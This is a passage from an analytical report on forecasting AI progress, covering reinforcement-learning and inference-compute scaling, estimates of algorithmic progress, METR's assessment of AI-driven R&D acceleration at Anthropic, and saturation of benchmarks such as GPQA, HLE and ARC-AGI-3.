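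To test how the base model affects reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A solution with any wrong move received a reward of 0. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

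For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. This supports continued investment in reinforcement learning, but not as a replacement for pretraining. For the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the chance that a single attempt was right but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

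Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games for *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They compared pairs of agents on the same levels and used the results to give each agent an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. Ratings rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would win about four comparisons out of five. The trend predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. However, these agents were not language models, and the largest used less than a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Zheng and colleagues also argue against expecting such laws in every environment.

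Together, the results make reinforcement learning look more predictable than Ord's few charts could show. They do not establish that it takes little compute for frontier models, and the S-shaped curve is a reason to expect falling returns unless developers keep improving the tasks and the base model.

### Thinking longer than in training

If a model can use reasoning only up to the length it was trained on, longer thinking requires more training compute. Early reasoning models seem to have had this limit. *Reasoning Cache*, a February 2026 paper on extending reasoning beyond its trained length, describes earlier methods that let models reason for about three or four times the length used in training before gains usually stopped.

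*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses "compute extrapolation" to mean improvement from spending more compute on a task than the model used in nearly all of its training. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year. The paper sets the baseline at a level of compute per task such that 99% of training compute went to attempts below it. If a model trained mostly on answers of up to 100,000 tokens keeps improving up to 2 million, its ceiling is 20 times the baseline. Such a model can gain from longer thinking without a matching increase in training compute. Outsiders usually can't confirm this for a particular model, because companies don't publish how long its training attempts were.

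Recent tests do show models benefiting from very large token budgets. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Whenever its context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, so some of the benefit may come from repeated tries.

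*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found large gains of this kind. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve. Newer models generally gained more from a larger budget than older ones. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because it had no good way to check its work.

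Training can also weaken a model's ability to benefit from longer thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit improved small models' performance within that limit but reduced their gains from additional tokens. Developers may therefore have to choose between efficient short answers and further improvement on long ones.

### What longer thinking costs

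A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. An extra $100 million of training spread over 10 billion requests adds one cent to the cost of each. Making each answer 30 times as long raises the cost of a one-cent request to 30 cents, however many people use the model.

The cost can be modest even for difficult work. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI research on cybersecurity tasks, reports an average cost of about $10 and a maximum of $60 per run with a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI also mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on a software project that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the same price per token as the cybersecurity runs, a billion tokens would cost $200 to $1,200.

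A higher bill also doesn't necessarily mean a model has become less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the task is larger from spending more relative to what a person would charge for it. In AISI's cyber and software tests, token use rose with human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long used 5 to 10 times as many tokens. By that measure, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays level or falls. But AISI's rounded examples, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to billions for a week's, imply a much steeper rise, so it remains unclear whether the cost per hour increases with longer tasks.

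The price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that prices generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

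Longer thinking explains more of the headline gains in some comparisons than in others. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that it explains most of them, and this fits the first reasoning models well. Later progress is harder to explain that way. AISI gave models from August 2024 to February 2026 the same 10 million tokens to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, and the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 out of 32. Raising the token budget tenfold increased the number of steps completed by at most 59%.

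The token budget still affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown therefore proposes comparing models by curves of performance against compute. When models are compared by single scores, a developer can make a new release look like a bigger jump by letting it think for longer.

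## Better training methods and AI help with research

Better methods can offset slower growth in training compute, but estimates of how fast methods improve range from about twofold to 20-fold a year. Researchers also disagree about whether methods can keep improving at the old rate without more compute. AI systems do a growing share of this research, and in 2026 Anthropic's models appear to have improved about twice as fast as before without faster growth in training compute.

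### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a certain loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a scaling law to many models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less compute the later ones needed to reach the same loss. The compute needed halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold gain per year (1.8 to 5.3), and it is the source of the common assumption that methods improve about threefold a year.

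Historical data may overstate the gains from better methods, because methods and compute budgets grew together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this could cut the total gain about tenfold, from 22,000× to roughly 2,000×. The yearly rate would fall much less, from 2.8× to about 2.2×.

Researchers can also remove one innovation at a time from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT did this with small transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but all the innovations together gave only 7.9-fold because their effects overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one further design change brings the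 total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold. The team attributes most of the gap to methods that help far more in large training runs than in small ones. It estimates that the gain for large runs was 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

| Source | What the compared models must match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | pretraining loss, from experiments and extrapolation | 2.1× |
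| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's pretraining loss | about 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining loss, from historical models | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues | capability across many benchmarks | 4× to 20× |

The last estimate is higher partly because benchmark scores reflect post-training and reasoning, while pretraining loss does not. That makes it the most relevant estimate for the next jump, but it is also the least certain because it depends on how much past progress one attributes to compute. Estimates from inside the companies might resolve this uncertainty, but outsiders mostly hear rumours. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year.

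### Methods that help more at larger scale

The clearest example is the transformer. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time. The MIT team trained both types at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extending the curves gives a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. The transformer's advantage kept growing after its invention because training runs grew.

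A second change of this kind came from the Chinchilla study, which found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Correcting this gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Together the two changes account for 88% of the team's estimated gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations since 2012 gave only about a 20-fold gain.

Davidson gives a simpler example with invented numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose this design is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the factor grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.8 at 10²² FLOP.

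| Training compute | Gain from the method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1× | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.8× | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4× | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A developer that adopts the design at 10²² FLOP and then scales up to 10²⁵ multiplies its training compute by 1,000 and its effective compute by about 2,200. Its measured efficiency would double again without any new ideas. If its training compute stayed at 10²² FLOP, the efficiency gain would stay at a factor of 1.8.

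Historical data, however, show little sign that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed the exponents of the scaling law to change over time, which should capture such growth, and found a negligible effect. But such data can't easily distinguish a method whose benefit grows with scale from one that appeared just as budgets were rising. The experiments avoid this problem, but the ratio of 352 comes from extending curves for very small models by several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's curve would change it a lot.

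### If training compute stops growing

The MIT team concludes that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. These limits would also make good methods harder to discover, because methods that help only in large runs look unpromising in small tests, and some might even look harmful.

The measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline method. As training compute grows, mixture-of-experts transformers become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is modeled as a constant factor of 2, so the yearly gain is zero. A long historical trend may therefore include a lot of growth that didn't come from new ideas.

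Davidson thinks this matters less for estimates that AI companies make themselves, because they probably compare each model with methods from only a year or so earlier. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3. To measure the gain from the new methods without more compute, it would have to test them at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5.

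In this example, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude in a year, with about 0.48 orders of magnitude coming from training compute and 0.52 from better methods. If training compute stopped growing, a forecast that kept the old rate of algorithmic progress would give 0.52, while the corrected figure is 0.40. The direct loss from compute is about four times as large as the indirect loss from slower progress in methods. Both losses would be smaller if compute growth only slowed. The true correction could be larger or smaller, since no company has published the comparison that Davidson asks for.

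### Whether progress needs experiments or researchers

Researchers use R&D compute to test their ideas. If progress is limited by how many tests they can run, slower growth in that compute will also slow the improvement of training methods. If progress is limited by a shortage of good ideas and skilled labour, more researchers or AI assistants can keep it going.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that lies between these views:

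speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling only labour raises the speed by 46%, doubling only R&D compute raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the combined input of labour and compute has to keep growing just to maintain a steady rate of improvement. In standard growth models, the long-run rate of progress is proportional to the growth rate of that input. Suppose research labour doubles every year and R&D compute grows 2.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did by one estimate. Suppose the growth of R&D compute then slows to 1.6-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

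| What limits research | Yearly growth of input before | Yearly growth after | Long-run fall in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 2.7× | 1.6× | 50% |
| Both, by Greenblatt's formula | 2.3× | 1.8× | 27% |
| Labour only | 2× | 2× | none |

The first row corresponds to the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which experiments are the only input. In the second row, labour could make up for the slowdown only if it tripled every year instead of doubling. AI assistance might achieve that, but hiring almost certainly could not. If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, even a very large increase in AI labour would leave researchers waiting for experiment results.

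These are long-run effects. After the first year of the slowdown, the research input in the second row is only about 20% below its old path, so a model due within about a year would lose little through this channel whichever view is right.

Nobody has settled whether bottlenecks would prevent self-improving AI from causing a long and rapid acceleration. In a note on the economics of self-improving AI, METR (2026) lists training compute, inference compute, experiments and data as possible bottlenecks, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it can't rule out such an acceleration.

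*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers an extreme slowdown where neither compute nor the number of human researchers grows. Progress can then accelerate only if AI systems improve fast enough in two ways. They must take over more research tasks, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise limit the pace of research. They must also do more work per unit of compute, because each task they take over would otherwise leave less of the fixed compute for the others.

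Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The estimated return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the range of tasks and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of simulations. That share was zero when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its assumed range and 85% when it was in the fastest fifth, so the result depends largely on the rate of algorithmic progress, over which there is wide disagreement. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

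### How much AI speeds up researchers

Companies' own figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the code each engineer contributed per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

In a July note on this figure, METR (2026) estimated how much producing eight times as much code could speed up research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else got faster, the speedup would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The real speedup would be smaller still if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

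In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that the model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and called that very unlikely.

Controlled experiments are more reliable but cover only narrow tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Both groups had AI help, so the speedup over working without AI was presumably larger. But much of AI research has no target as clear and easy to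 measure as a script's running time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as also listing measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's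 internal systems or unreleased models.

Chan and Huamani (2026) also reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR based its main public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

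When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks. The first possibility would weaken the finding considerably. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and fast progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to less well-defined work.

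METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

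Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities research.

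Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI below 2. The private version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

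### What else could explain the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in R&D compute as a whole. Tadepalli argues that this makes METR's 80% estimate too high. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a company has good reason to buy or reassign enough chips to test twice as many. By Greenblatt's formula, AI labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and the extra experiments for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in these proportions attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute.

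On this split, AI labour alone would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.4 times its earlier level, compared with 1.7 if it accounts for the full 80%. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic could expand its experiments as quickly as AI sped up its researchers. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, so it could certainly have expanded them a great deal. But if chips were too scarce or expensive for experiments to keep pace, AI labour accounts for more of the acceleration. If part of the acceleration came from more experiments, a slowdown in R&D compute would reverse some of it.

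nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could likewise be the effect of reasoning training, arriving a year later. This fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because one company's catching up would raise the industry's rate less than its own. It also fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration. Against it stands METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, which rests on redacted evidence.

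The finding surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The change was also harder to see in public data. Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the figures included newer internal models.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, thinks it points to much faster progress soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts by observing that researchers must have sped up far more than the models' overall progress did.

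Training compute and better methods both contribute to progress, but only methods sped up. If each used to contribute one unit a year, methods must now contribute three for the total to double from two to four, because training compute still contributes one. If training compute used to contribute a third of the total, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

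Labour is in turn only one input to better methods. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises the labour requirement to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

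Better models speed up researchers further, who then build better models sooner. Cotra concludes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her argument is stronger than a simple extension of a trend because, as easy ideas run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate. Even a steady doubled rate would therefore suggest that AI is helping more over time. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

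Tadepalli's point about R&D compute is the most direct reply. If experiments grew in step with labour, speeding up methods by a factor of 2 to 3 requires only 2 to 3 times as much of each, not 4 to 9 times as much labour. AI's effect on researchers would then be much smaller than Cotra infers. Each further speedup would also need more chips as well as better models, and the supply of chips can't compound within months. How much smaller the effect would be depends on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew, which the public evidence doesn't show. One year of data from one company is also too little to tell whether the rate of improvement has doubled and will stay there or is still rising.

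### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no runaway acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

In the simplest version of such a loop, if feedback is five times too weak to sustain itself, each improvement of 1 unit leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11. AI help would therefore add 11 to 25% to improvements from other sources, but progress would still slow if those sources ran out.

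Naam's best argument is that steady progress has always required exponentially growing resources. Developers have multiplied their compute and hired many more researchers, and capability has risen at a roughly steady rate, apart from the change that came with reasoning models. As research keeps getting harder, better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. This is a serious objection to assuming that every gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress.

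Part of the case quickly went out of date, however. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and six weeks later METR published its assessment, which included data from unreleased models. A doubled rate falls short of runaway acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with very weak feedback unless reasoning training or extra experiments caused most of the increase. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the return to efficiency is also far closer to the threshold than Naam's figures suggest, although its interval extends well below 1.

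The next model doesn't depend on whether the loop can sustain itself, because R&D compute is still growing and AI help only has to add to other sources of progress. Naam's objection matters more for later generations, when developers may have to find better methods while their stock of chips grows much more slowly.

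## Gains in answering hard questions

Current models already answer almost every question correctly on the best-known tests of hard questions, so the next model can gain very little on them, however much compute goes into it. Scores are still rising on some tests with room left, and on one of these, a year of progress at recent rates would add roughly 10 to 25 percentage points.

### What the tests ask

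A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. For years the standard benchmark was MMLU, a 2020 set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 44% on it, GPT-3.5 70% and GPT-4 86%. MMLU's creators estimated that specialists answering in their own subjects would score about 90%. Models have since passed that level (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). A 2024 audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key.

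GPQA Diamond is much harder. It has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, and its writers tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, reports that specialists in the field score about 65% and experts in other fields 34%. GPQA's creators calculated that specialists would have reached 74% without the clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

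The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to succeed MMLU, which had become too easy. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Most questions require a short exact answer, so guessing adds little to a score. Nobody is an expert in more than a few of the subjects, so a human baseline like GPQA's would be of little use.

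HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version of HLE with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, is one of the hardest general question sets in regular use in late 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the model gets one attempt at each question without tools, and a second language model checks whether its answer matches the key. The company now lists GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy tests.

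### Scores since GPT-3.5

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE | HLE-Diamond, no tools | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | – | – | short written reasoning |
| GPT-4 | 35.7% | – | – | short written reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | 71.4% | about 5%, no tools | – | no reasoning training |
| GPT-5 pro | 88.4% | 42%, with tools | – | extended reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2%, with tools | 64% | best effort setting |
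| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0%, with tools | 60% | best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 68% | maximum effort |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – | – | best effort setting |

The GPQA scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from a comparison Anthropic published alongside Claude 3 in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives the GPQA score for GPT-5 pro. For GPT-6 Astra and its competitors, OpenAI listed the best GPQA and HLE scores at any effort setting. The HLE-Diamond scores are from Artificial Analysis (2026).

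The table below corrects the log-odds for the 25% score expected from guessing on GPQA. It also shows the result if 2% of the questions were faulty, which would cap the score at 98%.

| Jump | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Same, if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 7.6 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 35.7 | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 pro | 17.0 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
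| GPT-5 pro to GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 | 1.18 | 1.68 |

The size of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is very uncertain because GPT-3.5 scored only 3 percentage points above the guessing rate, which is about one standard error on a test of 198 questions.

GPT-4.5 made the largest jump, even though it disappointed many users and had no reasoning training. But more than half of that gain had already appeared in GPT-4o, which scored 53.6%, and GPT-4.5 added a further 0.97 in log-odds. This is still a large improvement for a model whose main advance was more pretraining. It fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the attainable GPQA score in open-weight models depended closely on pretraining compute.

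Progress on GPQA may have slowed by a quarter or sped up by about a third, depending on whether none of the test's questions are faulty or six are. If every question is sound, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.45 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 pro (3.49 in 29 months) and by 1.10 a year from GPT-5 pro to GPT-6 Astra. If 2% of the questions are faulty, the later rate is 1.57. If 3% are faulty, which is six questions, the later rate is 2.1 and the earlier rate is 1.56.

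### How much a model can still gain on GPQA

At 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra misses about 8 of the 198 questions. A later model can gain at most 4 points, and faulty questions reduce this further. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 98%, a gain of only 2 points. If 4% are wrong, it gains nothing. If the error rate were as high as MMLU's, the limit would be 93.5%, which is below Astra's score. GPQA must therefore have a lower error rate than MMLU, or models sometimes match wrong answers in the key by luck or because they saw them in training.

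Near this limit, even a very large difference in training compute barely changes the score. Suppose, as a rough illustration based on GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. If no questions are faulty, ten times the compute would raise Astra's score by 2.5 points and a hundred times would raise it by 3.4 points. The two training runs would then differ by about two questions, or by about one if 2% of the questions are faulty.

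GPQA scores stopped tracking progress well before Astra. In There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, the top score rose only from 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, with no new record in April. But OpenAI's standard models gained more than 5 points on the ECI between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which was released in April.

A model that scores close to the maximum on a test can still become more reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all related versions. The single-attempt scores alone would have left almost no room to measure an improvement in consistency.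 Most of the remaining mistakes involved images, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

### Harder questions

The original HLE may also have few useful questions left, although scores are far below 100%. AI Stats, another results tracker, lists 64.7% with tools for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 65.0% in OpenAI's September comparison. OpenAI's best score didn't rise either, since GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 57.2% in April, the same as Astra.

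Faulty questions probably explain some of this. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. HLE's creators later estimated that about 18% of questions in those subjects were doubtful. If a fifth of all HLE questions were faulty, a score of 65% would be about 81% of the highest score a model could reach. But the error rate may be lower in other subjects, so this limit is probably pessimistic.

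HLE-Diamond should be less affected. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in October with 68%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so both must have scored at least 68% if Opus 5.5's score had not changed.

Progress has been faster in mathematics and physics, where answers are easier to check. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about two months later. That is a gain of 2.1 in log-odds, compared with only 0.3 between the same two models on GPQA. The exact size of the FrontierMath gain is unreliable because Astra may have left only one problem unsolved, but it still shows that GPQA alone would be a misleading measure of Astra's improvement.

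The physics benchmark CritPt v2 shows how evaluators deal with saturation. It has 70 research-level questions, but seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis removed those 30 and scores models on the other 40, letting them run code. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on this harder subset. If it solves the 30 removed questions every time, its score on the full set would be 84%. Removing questions that leading models reliably solve leaves more room for future models to differ, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

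### Learning a new game

High scores on academic questions could come largely from knowledge absorbed in training. Such knowledge helps much less on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, and about 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline.

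When the benchmark launched in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. Later results rose extremely fast:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the November results, which are ARC Prize figures. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse more of its earlier work.

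On the standard setup, the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is 3.0 in log-odds. This is only roughly comparable with gains on GPQA, because the ARC score isn't simply the share of games solved. Changing the setup while keeping the same model at maximum effort raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a larger gain of 3.7, and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. With no reasoning effort, the model still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup. Better memory can therefore look like a very large jump in intelligence even though the model's training hasn't changed.

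The improvement in learning was still real. At maximum effort on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, a result that recall of facts can't explain. It turned each game into a compact set of rules and symbols, which it used to predict what would happen next. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not consider the result proof of human-level general intelligence.

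ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a new test. Less than six months after its launch, a model had reached 99.9% on the adapted setup. Even a much better model could gain only a tenth of a point there, while scores on the standard setup could still rise by almost 30 points.

### The next gain on an unsaturated test

HLE-Diamond is a reasonable test for a forecast because GPT-6 Astra's 64% is well below the maximum and the questions cover many subjects. Its history is too short to provide a yearly rate of improvement, so the rate has to come from older tests. GPQA gives 1.1 to 1.6 in log-odds a year for the most recent generation. On HLE with tools, the rise from GPT-5 pro's 42% to Astra's 57.2% gives about 0.6. A plausible range is therefore 0.6 to 1.6.

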